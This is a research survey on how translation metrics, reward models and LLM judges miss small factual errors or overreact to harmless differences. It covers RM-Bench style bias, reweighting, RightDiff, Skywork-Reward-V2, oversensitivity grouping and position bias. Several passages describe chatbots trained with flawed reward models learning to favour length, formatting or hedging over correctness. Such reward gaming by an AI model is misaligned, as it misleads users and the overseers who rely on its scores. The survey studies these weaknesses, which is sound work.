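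The shared task contains further evidence for this explanation. When the organisers replaced a word with its antonym, COMET again ordered about 99.8% of the near-copies correctly. They also collected 177 pairs of real system translations in which one translation reversed the source's meaning or sentiment and the other did not. These translations could also differ in other ways, and COMET ordered only 117 pairs (66%) correctly. TER, which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, ordered 132 correctly. The two sets of pairs are not directly comparable, because the 177 pairs are in a different language and mostly contain abusive text, but the drop in COMET's accuracy is what we would expect from Amrhein and Sennrich's reply.

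The near-copy result is also evidence against the 2021 claim that such choices need special training. COMET was trained on ratings of ordinary translations, yet even a version given only the source and the translation, without a reference, ranked the translations correctly for over 99% of the changed numbers. However, this test was easier than the council example, because the random replacement numbers would rarely occur in the source, whereas the council report contains both Monday and Tuesday.

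How heavily a metric should penalize wrong numbers and names depends on what the reader needs. In the scoring scheme that Google's raters used for the shared task, most major errors carry a penalty of 5 points, most minor errors 1 point and minor punctuation errors 0.1. If a wrong year counts as major, a translation with only that error scores better than one with six 1-point errors, but a reader who needs the date would prefer the second. Amrhein and Sennrich counted wrong numbers and names but did not have people rate the chosen translations as a whole, so we can't conclude that COMET's choices were worse overall.

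*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) found that current metrics track meaning more closely than fluency when they rank whole translation systems, so learned metrics probably don't miss wrong numbers and names simply because they reward fluent writing. It also found that human scores for meaning and for fluency disagreed on 26% to 33% of system pairs, and on those pairs a single metric score can agree with only one of them. A metric that favours meaning overall can still give the wrong weight to the words that carry it. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) reports that automatic metrics agreed rather well with human judgments but were poor at capturing the relative importance of salient words.

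### Retraining COMET

If COMET underweights wrong numbers because its training data contain too few of them, adding some should help. Amrhein and Sennrich altered numbers and names in about 61,000 rated translations, lowered their ratings and mixed them with the 640,000 original examples. When they lowered the ratings by 0.8 standard deviations, the most they tried, a changed number reduced the score by 0.393 instead of 0.037, which was more than a changed noun did. The metric's agreement with human rankings of translation systems hardly changed.

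The selections improved far less. The match score for numbers rose from 90.3 to 92.7 in English, closing about two fifths of the gap to beam search, and from 89.1 to 90.2 in German, closing about one sixth. Larger shares of synthetic examples did not help. The researchers suspect that COMET's pretrained component represents different numbers too similarly for later training to undo. This is hard to reconcile with the tenfold increase in the penalty, which requires the retrained metric to tell the numbers apart. The metric may instead have learned to penalise a wrong number in the fairly good translations it trained on, with this carrying over only partly to random samples that have many other faults.

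### Combining metrics

Another remedy is to select with several metrics at once. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) drew 128 translations of each passage from Gemini 1.0 Pro, ranked them by each metric, and picked the one with the best average rank. Human raters then marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs.

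Selecting translations with a single metric generally did no better than greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next word at every step. Accuracy fell for most language pairs, even though scores on other learned metrics improved. The best combination of metrics, which included learned metrics and word-overlap measures such as BLEU, did significantly better than greedy decoding.

In one Chinese passage, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers that it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. Two leading metrics, MetricX and XCOMET-XXL, each selected a translation in which the seller says the item is out of stock. XCOMET-XXL scored it 1.000, against 0.999 for the accurate greedy translation. Two other metrics gave the false version clearly lower scores (0.70 against 0.83, and 0.68 against 0.74), and the best combination did not select it.

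Kovacs and colleagues suggest that combining metrics works because different metrics have different biases. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) also names combining metrics as a promising remedy. The human ratings did not include a separate count of wrong numbers and names, so we don't know how much it helps with those.

The finding also means that automatic scores can't establish whether a new selection method works. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warns that its automatic ranking may favour systems that use MBR or reranking, and leaves the official ranking to human evaluation. The same caution applies to *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026), which judged its results with the same metrics it used for selection. Its method compares each candidate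 and sample in both directions, with each serving in turn as the reference, and adjusts how much each direction counts. There is little reason to expect this to fix wrong numbers, because a metric that gives a digit too little weight in both directions will still do so after the two are combined.

### Newer metrics

Current metrics are built on stronger pretrained models. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) built a metric on Gemma 3, an open Google model, and trained it on human ratings plus a small share of synthetic bad translations. The faults listed for these include missing content, unrelated text and missing punctuation, but not wrong numbers or names. On pairs of English–German translations, the metric matched the human verdict (better, worse or tied) 55.5% of the time, up from 53.2% for its predecessor.

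In *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026) found that rankings by reference-free metrics often did not match the quality that people finally assigned. The match was worse for translations by general-purpose language models than for those by older translation systems.

Metrics still handle names poorly. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) found no metric that reliably detected a substituted title or rank. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) kept each translation fixed and put a wrong name in the reference, for example Pablo Picasso in place of the painter Vicente Siso, which should lower the translation's score. XCOMET-XXL instead gave a higher score in 38% of cases when the fewest names were changed and in 9% when the most were changed. For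 MetricX-24-XXL, the shares were 30% and 12%.

These figures may show that the metrics gave the errors too little weight, more than that they failed to detect them. A wrong name in the reference should reduce its overlap with the translation, yet the chrF score rose by 43 points out of 100 on average, most likely because the altered references were otherwise much closer to the translation's wording than the clean ones were. If so, the metrics had to weigh one wrong name against many harmless differences, as COMET did in the sampled pools.

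Kim and colleagues also averaged each metric with a reference-free version, which uses only the source and the translation, and found no improvement. Averaging could not have helped, because the source and translation were the same for both references, and so was the added score. In a selection task the candidate translations differ, so a reference-free metric could still help to choose between two names.

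## Reward models and one-word errors: the RM-Bench test

*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows the scores that the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave to three versions of a one-sentence answer about Schrödinger's cat. The correct version, which said the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, with the cat both alive and dead until someone looks, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. A third version kept the error, added a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and scored 4.66.

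URM-LLaMa-3-8B is a reward model, a language model trained on preferences to score answers. Developers use these models for best-of-N selection and for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Best-of-N would return the longest of these three answers, even though that answer is wrong. In RLHF, a chatbot that had written the short wrong answer would gain 0.01 points for correcting the physics and 0.19 for adding the clause.

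### A loss made of differences

The training data are prompts with two answers each, one of them marked as better. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x, y₊ for the preferred answer and y₋ for the other. Training minimises the average of

L = −ln σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The function σ turns the score gap into a probability that y₊ is the preferred answer. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which resembles Thurstone's law but uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one. For the two short cat answers, the gap of 0.01 gives the correct one a 50.2% probability of being preferred. Against the longer wrong answer, the correct one has a 45.5% probability.

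The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes nothing. Training therefore requires only the right order within each prompt, not a threshold that works across prompts, which suits a selector. Training also keeps widening the gap after the order is right. The loss's slope with respect to the gap is −(1 − σ(gap)), which is about −0.5 for the cat pair, so training on that pair would force its two scores apart. By contrast, the 2021 selector's ranking term, with its margin of 0, was flat as soon as the correct summary was ahead.

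It matters which pairs the model trains on. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features that the underlying language model computes, r = w·f(x, y). One training step then changes the weights in proportion to

(1 − σ(gap)) × (f(x, y₊) − f(x, y₋))

Features that the two answers share cancel. The short cat answers differ in little except the physics, so little else can get credit. Two answers by different chatbots may differ in length, tone and layout as well as in correctness, and every difference gets some of the credit. (In practice training usually adjusts the features too, but the loss still depends only on the gap.)

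Reward models give too much weight to length. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier findings that the longer answer is preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets, and that reward models amplify this imbalance. Suppose a model's only input were which answer was longer, and the longer one won 60% of the time. Its loss would be lowest if it always scored the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher, which is about forty times the penalty for "entanglement".

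### Three styles, nine comparisons

RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts in four domains, each with a right and a wrong answer. For the 129 chat prompts, Liu and colleagues inserted factual errors into answers, and people checked that each answer was correctly labelled as right or wrong. For the 529 mathematics and 228 programming prompts, the researchers had GPT-4o answer each one several times and kept one correct and one incorrect answer, judged by the known solution or by running tests on the code. Each of the 441 safety prompts pairs a refusal with a response that complies. The refusal is right if the request is harmful and wrong if the request only sounds alarming, as with a question about killing an enemy in a video game.

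Only the chat part of RM-Bench contains planted errors. Two attempts at a mathematics problem can take different routes from the first line, and a refusal looks nothing like an answer. The overall score weights the four domains equally, so three quarters of it is not directly related to small edits.

Every answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Three count as easy because the right answer has the richer style, three as normal because the styles match, and three as hard because the wrong answer has the richer style.

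Even in the chat domain, the detailed right and wrong answers differ by more than a swapped term, since the wrong ones average 406 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the right ones 351. The concise right and wrong answers both average 40 tokens. The closest match to the cat pair is therefore the comparison between concise chat answers, which is one of the 36 combinations of domain and style that make up the overall score. The main results don't report it separately.

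### Scores in 2024

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 models. Three from their top twenty show the range of behaviour:

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

The Skywork model had the best average, but its accuracy was 46.6% on hard comparisons, where style favoured the wrong answer. Guessing would give 50%. (The paper's abstract describes 46.6% as an average, but the results list it as hard accuracy.) The model was right on 28.4% of hard comparisons in mathematics and 30.7% in programming.

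The Skywork model's easy and hard accuracies can be used to estimate how much style affected its scores. Suppose the right answer's lead in score is normally distributed with mean δ and standard deviation τ when the styles match, and a richer style adds b to an answer's score. Easy accuracy is then Φ((δ + b)/τ) and hard accuracy is Φ((δ − b)/τ). The Skywork figures give δ = 0.57τ and b = 0.66τ, so a richer style raised the score slightly more than being right did. These values predict a normal accuracy of 72%, close to the actual 74.7%. The estimate is rough because it pools four very different domains.

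SOLAR has the opposite bias, towards shorter answers. It also had the best chat score of the twenty models, 78.6% against 71.3% for the runner-up, but I would not take that as proof that it was good at spotting errors. A bias towards shorter answers raises a model's score on the hard comparisons. In the chat domain it also raises the score on the normal ones, because the detailed wrong answers are about 16% longer than the right ones.

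Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reward for an answer can then be the logarithm of its probability under the trained chatbot minus the logarithm of its probability under the chatbot before training. With the same training data, this score beat an ordinary reward model by 2.0 to 5.3 points on four preference datasets, but lost by 3.3 to 9.5 points without the subtraction. The subtraction serves much the same purpose as Tam and colleagues' correction for awkward wording in summaries.

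RM-Bench was also meant to predict how well chatbots trained with a reward model would perform. Across four reward models and their chatbots, the correlation between benchmark scores and chatbot performance was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for the older benchmark RewardBench. That is an improvement, though the abstract somewhat overstates it by saying that the two correlate "strongly".

Part of the difficulty may come from reducing a whole answer to one number. A typical reward model computes its score from the internal representation of the last token, which can miss a flaw earlier in the answer, while averaging over all tokens can dilute the flaw. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) added layers that rework the representations, then mixed three ways of combining them in proportions that depend on the prompt. With Qwen3-8B as the base, normal accuracy rose from 73.9% to 76.8% and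 the chat score from 63.0% to 66.9%. With the smaller Phi-3.5-mini, normal accuracy rose by almost six points, but hard accuracy fell from 34.7% to 21.1%, which suggests that a more sensitive readout picks up style as well as mistakes.

### Taking the style bonus away

If the bias comes from the training pairs, reweighting them should reduce it. Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a reward model on an ordinary preference dataset and estimated how giving each training pair more weight would change the model's loss on the easy, normal and hard parts of RM-Bench. They then solved for weights that would make the model worse on the easy part and better on the hard part, and retrained it from scratch with those weights.

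Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, and easy accuracy fell by nearly the same amount, from 87.6% to 73.6%. By the calculation above, the style bonus for long, formatted answers shrank by about two thirds. Normal accuracy, where style can't help, went from 70.6% to 69.1%, so the model got no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

A finer version with separate targets for each domain gained 10.2 points on hard comparisons and lost only 5.6 on easy ones. Its normal accuracy was 71.2%, again almost unchanged. Both versions used RM-Bench to choose the weights, so their RM-Bench results are not an independent test. On the separate benchmark RewardBench 2, they lost 1.4 and 4.3 points.

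This is a useful check on any claim that a reward model has become sensitive to subtle errors, because a rise in hard accuracy alone may only mean that the model stopped favoring answers with bullet points.

### Listing the differences first

A generative reward model writes out an evaluation before it gives a verdict. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, trained one to start from what distinguishes the two answers. It works in four stages:

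1. It lists the differences, with quotations, and marks each as material or immaterial. A difference in length or layout is immaterial unless the prompt asks for one.
2. It turns the material differences into criteria, which must not reveal the correct answer or mention either candidate.
3. It compares the two answers on each criterion.
4. It weighs those verdicts and picks a winner.

For the two short cat answers, the first stage should find a single material difference, the name of the quantum effect. For the longer answer, it should also set the extra clause aside. Listing differences can find the detail to check, as showing GPT-4 the unedited summary did on SummEdits. But judging that detail, which happens only at the third stage, requires knowing which effect the cat illustrates, and the list can't supply that knowledge.

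A much larger language model, Qwen3.5-397B, generated the training examples by performing the four stages separately. When it wrote the criteria, it saw the list of differences but not the answers, so it could not invent criteria to justify a favourite. The researchers discarded examples that picked the wrong winner or contained quotations that did not occur in the answers. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 of the remaining examples.

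The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model on 5,000 further pairs. The model had judged each candidate pair eight times, and they kept only the pairs it got right between two and six times. The learning method compares the rewards of several attempts at the same pair, so the model learns little from pairs it always or never gets right. Chen, Huang and colleagues describe the chosen pairs as near the model's decision boundary. Nearness here means that the model's choice varies between attempts, which is a different sense from the one in the 2021 argument. It can apply to two long essays that have almost no sentences in common.

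The reward for each attempt is a product:

reward = (1 if the winner is right, otherwise 0) × (share of the reference differences and criteria that the attempt matched)

Another language model matches the statements to reference items. Each statement can match only one item, and surplus statements don't count, which removes the incentive to be vague or to list everything.

RightDiff scored 76.1% on RM-Bench and 73.1% on the chat part. After fine-tuning alone, the model scored 73.5% overall. When reinforcement learning rewarded only the right winner, the score fell to 71.8%, and the share of correct verdicts with the wrong reasons rose from 11.5% to 21.6%. With the full reward, that share was 5.1%. The winner-only version improved by 1.2 points on RewardBench, an older and easier test, so testing on RewardBench alone would have missed the decline.

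Listing the differences seems to explain only a little of the good result. A sister project with some of the same researchers, *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), started from the same pool of 109,000 preference pairs and the same Qwen3-8B. Its model writes criteria and judges each one but doesn't list differences. During training, a separate model that was shown one criterion at a time checked those judgments. The trained model scored 75.7% on RM-Bench and 71.2% on chat. The model that lists differences scored 0.4 points higher overall and 1.9 points higher on chat, which has only 129 prompts. The two projects differed in other ways, such as the amount of fine-tuning, but leads this small are weak evidence that the list helps. Supervising the reasons as well as the verdict seems to have mattered more.

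The training pool also contained pairs of programs in which one was a copy of the other with a bug deliberately added, the kind of near-copies that the 2021 argument recommends. Yet RightDiff scored 63.2% on RM-Bench's programming part, slightly below GPT-4o, which scored 63.6% without such training. RM-Bench's programs are separate attempts, so training on planted bugs may have improved a skill that the test doesn't measure.

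### Newer scores, and an older model in front

Chen, Huang and colleagues write that RightDiff surpasses all open-source reward models and the leading proprietary judges. The proprietary judges they compare it with are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. They also omit the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025) had released more than a year earlier. These models give each answer a single number and are trained with the plain pairwise loss described above.

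| Model | RM-Bench overall | Chat part |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8% | – |
| RightDiff (Qwen3-8B) | 76.1% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-32B as a judge | 72.6% | – |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 72.5% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-8B as a judge | 67.6% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge | 61.0% | 62.5% |

The two Qwen3 judges' scores come from *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026), which tested several models on 70% of RM-Bench's prompts in October 2026. The Skywork model scored 92.3% in those tests, so its lead does not depend on its makers' own testing. The Qwen3 judges had to answer in at most 64 tokens, and longer reasoning might have raised their scores.

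Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 86.5% on hard comparisons, compared with 46.6% for the best model of 2024. Its normal accuracy was 95.0%, so unlike the reweighted model, it had improved at judging content. By the rough calculation, it gives correctness almost four times as much weight as style. An experimental version, which was also trained on rejected pairs with their labels reversed, scored 96.0% overall and 93.5% on hard comparisons.

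The researchers kept the old loss and changed the data, selecting 26 million preference pairs from 40 million. People checked the labels of a small part, and language models used those checked examples as a guide to label many more. The procedure repeatedly looked for pairs resembling those that the current reward model got wrong. In a trial of one round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. In a second trial, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, while those who also had guidelines, search engines and other tools raised it by 3.2. The difference makes sense for errors like "entanglement", because an annotator who can't tell which word is right can only label the pair by its style.

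The starting model mattered too. Training Qwen3-8B on the same data gave a score of 82.6%, ten points lower than with the Llama model of about the same size.

These results weaken the case for special training on near-copies, since an ordinary reward model trained on general preference data scored above 90%. They don't settle the question, because the 26 million training pairs may well include many near-copies, and the published results don't give the Skywork model's score on chat, the only part of the test with planted errors.

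They also complicate the advice to compare candidates side by side. The Skywork model scores each answer alone, yet it beat every judge in the table that saw both. A reward model's training loss acts directly on the gap between the two answers' scores, and those scores are not rounded as GPT-5's separate scores were in Landesberg's experiment. Separate scoring also avoids errors caused by the order of the answers. When Nandakishore swapped them, Qwen3-8B changed its choice in 21.9% of cases and the Skywork model in 0.2%. When the right answer was the shorter one, Qwen3-8B chose the longer in 34.2% of cases and Skywork in 8.2%.

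One model in his test, CLM-v0.1-8B, shows that separate scoring is not enough. It picks the answer whose embedding best fits the question. Order and length barely affected its choices, but it scored 50.8% on RM-Bench, no better than guessing. Embeddings that are nearly identical for a sentence and its negation would produce this result, though the experiment did not examine the cause.

### More candidates and harder questions

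In five of the six parts of *RewardBench 2* (2025), a model must pick the one right answer among four, so a random pick succeeds 25% of the time. The other part has several right answers per prompt and is scored differently, partly on whether equally good answers get similar scores. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) notes that several language models wrote the answers to the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, which makes near-copies unlikely. In Nandakishore's test, the Skywork model was less accurate with a larger pool, choosing correctly in 95.0% of the pairs and 87.6% of the sets of four. If its errors on the three wrong answers were independent, it would choose correctly in 0.95³ = 85.7% of the sets.

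Skywork-Reward-V2 still led that benchmark's public ranking when *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined it in March. It scored lowest on precise instruction-following, at 66.2%, while Claude Opus 4 scored 41.9%. This part of the benchmark is the closest to the problem of small errors, because an answer can fail by breaking one specific instruction while doing everything else well.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery, 2024) uses pairs of answers to difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, labelled for correctness rather than taste. GPT-4o did only slightly better than chance. Reasoning models later did far better, but unevenly. According to Liu, Zeng and colleagues, raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy from 69.4% to 89.8% on reasoning questions, but only from 63.0% to 67.5% on knowledge questions. Skywork-Reward-V2,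 which does no written reasoning, scored 76.6% on the knowledge questions. Longer reasoning helps a judge recheck a derivation, but it helps less when the judge doesn't know the relevant fact.

*FormalRewardBench* also tests newer general models on planted errors, in formal proofs. It has 250 pairs of a correct and an incorrect proof, and in 50 of them the incorrect proof differs by a single small change, such as replacing one assumption with a similar one. When Claude Opus 4.5 scored proofs separately, it scored the correct one higher in 70.1% of all pairs. When it compared the two proofs directly, it chose the correct one in both orders of presentation in 59.8% of pairs, while random guessing would give 25%. GPT-5.2 scored 48.9% and 39.7%. Ties count as failures in the separate scoring, so GPT-5.2 did not necessarily score the incorrect proof higher in the remaining 51.1% of pairs. Claude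 Opus 4.5 also helped produce the incorrect proofs, which could have made them easier or harder for it to judge. Both models have since had successors.

Judges miss fewer errors in ordinary reasoning written in words and formulas. *C2-Faith* (2026) planted errors in chains of reasoning and had GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini look for them. All three caught a large share. The few errors that fooled every judge were mostly changes of wording that still sounded plausible and contradicted no formula, much like "entanglement" in the cat answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest detection rate, but it also wrongly flagged 29.6% of the unaltered chains. Such false alarms would affect a selector less than a detector, as long as whatever triggered them appeared in both candidates.

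## When a selector sees differences that do not matter

RM-Bench pairs right answers with wrong ones. But many prompts have several equally good answers, and a selection model can also go wrong by scoring those differently. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this oversensitivity in *Discretizing Reward Models*. Their main example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019".

### Six correct names

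Six of the eight candidate answers name someone who won a title that year. These are some of the scores from Skywork V1, an earlier reward model from the family that led RM-Bench:

| Answer | Title in 2019 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Men's singles | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Women's doubles | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Women's doubles | −8.2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Men's doubles | −15.4 |
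| Jack Sock | None | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | Men's doubles | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | None | −21.9 |

(The sixth winner was Simona Halep, in the women's singles.)

Strýcová and Hsieh won the same title as partners, but their scores are 6.5 points apart. Cabal and Farah were also partners, and Farah scored below Sock, who won nothing there that year. Djokovic is arguably a better answer than a doubles player, because most people who ask have the singles in mind, but that would not explain these differences.

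To measure both kinds of error, Viswanathan and colleagues choose a tolerance ε and treat any smaller score gap as a tie. For two answers a and b with scores r(a) and r(b),

discriminative ability = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε), when a is better than b

specificity = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε), when a and b are equally good

Oversensitivity is 1 minus specificity. Benchmarks made of right–wrong pairs measure only discriminative ability, with ε at zero.

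At a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 clearly separates winners from non-winners in 10 of 12 pairs of Wimbledon answers, a discriminative ability of 83.3%. Both failures involve Farah. Its published specificity is only 25%, though the rounded scores allow at most three ties among the 16 equal pairs, which would make it 19%. Another reward model, ArmoRM, did worse on both measures, with a discriminative ability of 58.3% and a specificity of 18.7% at a tolerance suited to its smaller scale.

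### Perfect order, unequal scores

A model can order every right–wrong pair correctly and still be oversensitive. Suppose right answers should score 1 and wrong ones 0, and the model's error is always less than 0.5. Right answers then score between 0.5 and 1.5, and wrong ones between −0.5 and 0.5. So every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, but two right answers could score 0.6 and 1.4.

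A tolerance can't fully repair this. Those two right answers are 0.8 apart, while a right answer at 0.6 and a wrong one at 0.4 are only 0.2 apart. Any tolerance wide enough to make the first pair a tie also hides the difference in the second. If the errors are independent and every size of error is equally likely, the trade-off is

discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

specificity = 1 − (1 − ε)²

average of the two = 1/2 + ε − 3ε²/4

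The average of discriminative ability and specificity is highest at a tolerance of ε = 2/3, where they are 7/9 and 8/9 and average 5/6. A threshold at 0.5 avoids the trade-off because it depends on each score's value rather than the gap between scores. It turns every right answer's score into 1 and every wrong answer's into 0, so both measures reach 100%.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. Quality has only two levels, the score rises linearly with quality, and the errors are independent, evenly spread and equally large at both levels. The errors also never make a wrong answer score higher than a right one, so a perfect threshold exists by assumption. The Wimbledon scores violate this last assumption, because Sock scores higher than Farah.

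The 5/6 figure depends just as much on the set-up, in which the two ranges of scores touch. If the errors never exceeded a quarter of a point, a tolerance of 0.5 would separate the pairs perfectly, and raw scores would reach 100% too. Proving that a good threshold exists also doesn't show where it is, and it may vary from prompt to prompt.

Viswanathan and colleagues also analyse normally distributed errors, which let the two ranges overlap. Neither method is then perfect, but a threshold halfway between the levels still gives the higher average. But that average is a poor guide for a selector that must pick one answer. If the levels are two standard deviations of error apart, the paper's formulas imply that raw scores put a right answer above a wrong one 92% of the time. Thresholding puts 71% of such pairs in the right order and ties 27%, so breaking ties at random would give 84%, which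 is worse than using the raw scores.

### Grouping scores with dropout

In practice nobody knows the levels in advance, so the researchers estimate which scores are too close to tell apart. The reward model scores each answer four times with 2% dropout, which switches off random parts of the neural network, and the spread of the four scores indicates how uncertain the score is. From this the researchers calculate the probability that the scores of each pair of answers differ by less than a chosen amount Δ. Answers go into the same group only if that probability exceeds a cutoff for every pair in the group. Each group then gets a whole-number score, in order of the groups' average scores.

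For the Skywork models, Δ is 10 and the cutoff is 0.8, both tuned on only 13 handwritten prompts. These settings are coarse enough that two winners could end up in a group with two non-winners, since Cabal, Farah, Sock and Hingis all lie within 10 points of one another.

The main test used the Ties part of *RewardBench 2*, which has 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Viswanathan and colleagues rescaled the scores for each prompt and treated gaps of up to 10% of their spread as ties. The table gives the results before and after grouping as percentages. The last column shows the share of prompts on which every right answer outscored every wrong one.

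| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | All right above all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 99.0 → 74.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 88.2 → 67.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 83.3 → 35.3 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 68.6 → 36.3 |

The average of the first two measures rose for all four models, by 1.5 to 11.4 points. The measure in the last column, which makes up 60% of the benchmark's official Ties score, fell sharply for all four. The other 40% depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. Grouping lowered the official score by 6 to 23 points. Viswanathan and colleagues rightly object that this score tolerates a good deal of oversensitivity, but for Skywork V1, grouping also left about a quarter of the prompts with at least one wrong answer tied with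 or ranked above a right one.

Averaging the four dropout scores did not improve Skywork V1's specificity (42.2%, against 42.4% for the raw scores). This suggests that the model's preference for some right answers over others is systematic, since random error would average out.

### Picking an answer and training on the scores

Score differences among right answers are harmless as long as a right answer scores highest. Someone who wants the name of one Wimbledon winner loses nothing if best-of-N always returns Djokovic. The differences do harm when they are larger than the penalty for an error, as with COMET, whose scores changed three times as much between two good translations as they did for a wrong number. Such differences also do harm when the only right answer in the pool is one the selector scores low, as when Skywork V1 would pick Sock from a pool of Farah and Sock.

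*RewardBench 2* gives some evidence that seeing differences that do not matter does fairly little harm when a selector only has to pick one answer. Its researchers had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question from seven other tests. The models' overall benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their choices, but their scores on the Ties part predicted the choices less well. The researchers' explanation is that none of the seven tests directly requires the skill that Ties measures.

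Reinforcement learning instead uses the scores to train the model. GRPO, a common training algorithm, samples several answers to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If the two answers are Djokovic and Cabal, the average is −8.35, so training makes Djokovic more likely and Cabal less likely, although both are right. When every sampled answer is right, the model learns only from such gaps. GRPO also rescales the gaps within each group, which enlarges small ones.

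Viswanathan and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a deliberately flawed reward model. In 80% of its training pairs, the preferred answer followed the instructions. In the other 20%, both answers were equally correct and the preferred one contained hedging words such as "possibly". A chatbot trained on the raw scores got better at following instructions and then worse, while its hedging kept increasing. It answered a riddle with "You could be a Casino possibly" and kept hedging. The chatbot trained on grouped scores hedged less and answered "I am a Casino". Even when hedging was preferred in only 10% of the pairs, training on the raw scores made the chatbot somewhat worse.

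The results with real reward models are less clear. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four reward models and two training settings, then evaluated it on three tests of mathematics and instruction-following. Grouped scores did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and the paper reports no significant losses in the other 14. But with only three runs per setting, a large loss can fail to be significant. For example, grouping lowered the average MATH score with Skywork V2 from 51.6% to 33.4% because one run collapsed.

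Grouping improved MATH results most with ArmoRM, from 20.8% to 45.1%, but the chatbot had scored 47.2% before this training, so grouping mostly prevented the training from making the chatbot worse. We also can't be sure that lower oversensitivity was the reason, because replacing scores with small whole numbers also removes extreme values.

### Judges that follow the order

When a language model compares two answers side by side, their order also should not matter. Slightly different answers are harder to judge than identical ones, which the judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) always called a tie.

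Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, collected over 150,000 judgments from 15 models. On one of their two benchmarks, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the same winner in 82% of cases after the two answers were swapped, and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 57%. The better judges gave the same verdict over 95% of the time when they saw the same prompt again, so most of the changes came from the order rather than chance. Verdicts also changed more often when the answers were closer in quality, but this is partly a result of the method. It estimated quality from the judges' own verdicts and counted a changed verdict as half a win for each side, so many changed verdicts make two answers look equally good.

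Human ratings avoid this circularity. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) had six models compare 200 school texts that teachers had already compared for readability. When the order of the texts was swapped, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict 66% of the time for the quarter of pairs that the teachers' ratings placed closest together and 96% of the time for the quarter furthest apart. For Gemma-3-4B, a much weaker judge, the figures were 9% and 46%. All six models showed the same pattern, here and on 200 student essays. The direction of the bias was less stable. When a swap changed GPT-5.4-mini's verdict, the model had favoured the first text 97% of the time for readability but only 3% for essays.

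Order also affects judgments of summaries and truthfulness. In *BayesJudge* (2026), reversing the order changed Claude Haiku 4.5's preference on 908 pairs of summaries, and in 794 of them the model chose whichever came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) asked judges which of two answers was more truthful, and on average they gave the same verdict in both orders only 61.9% of the time.

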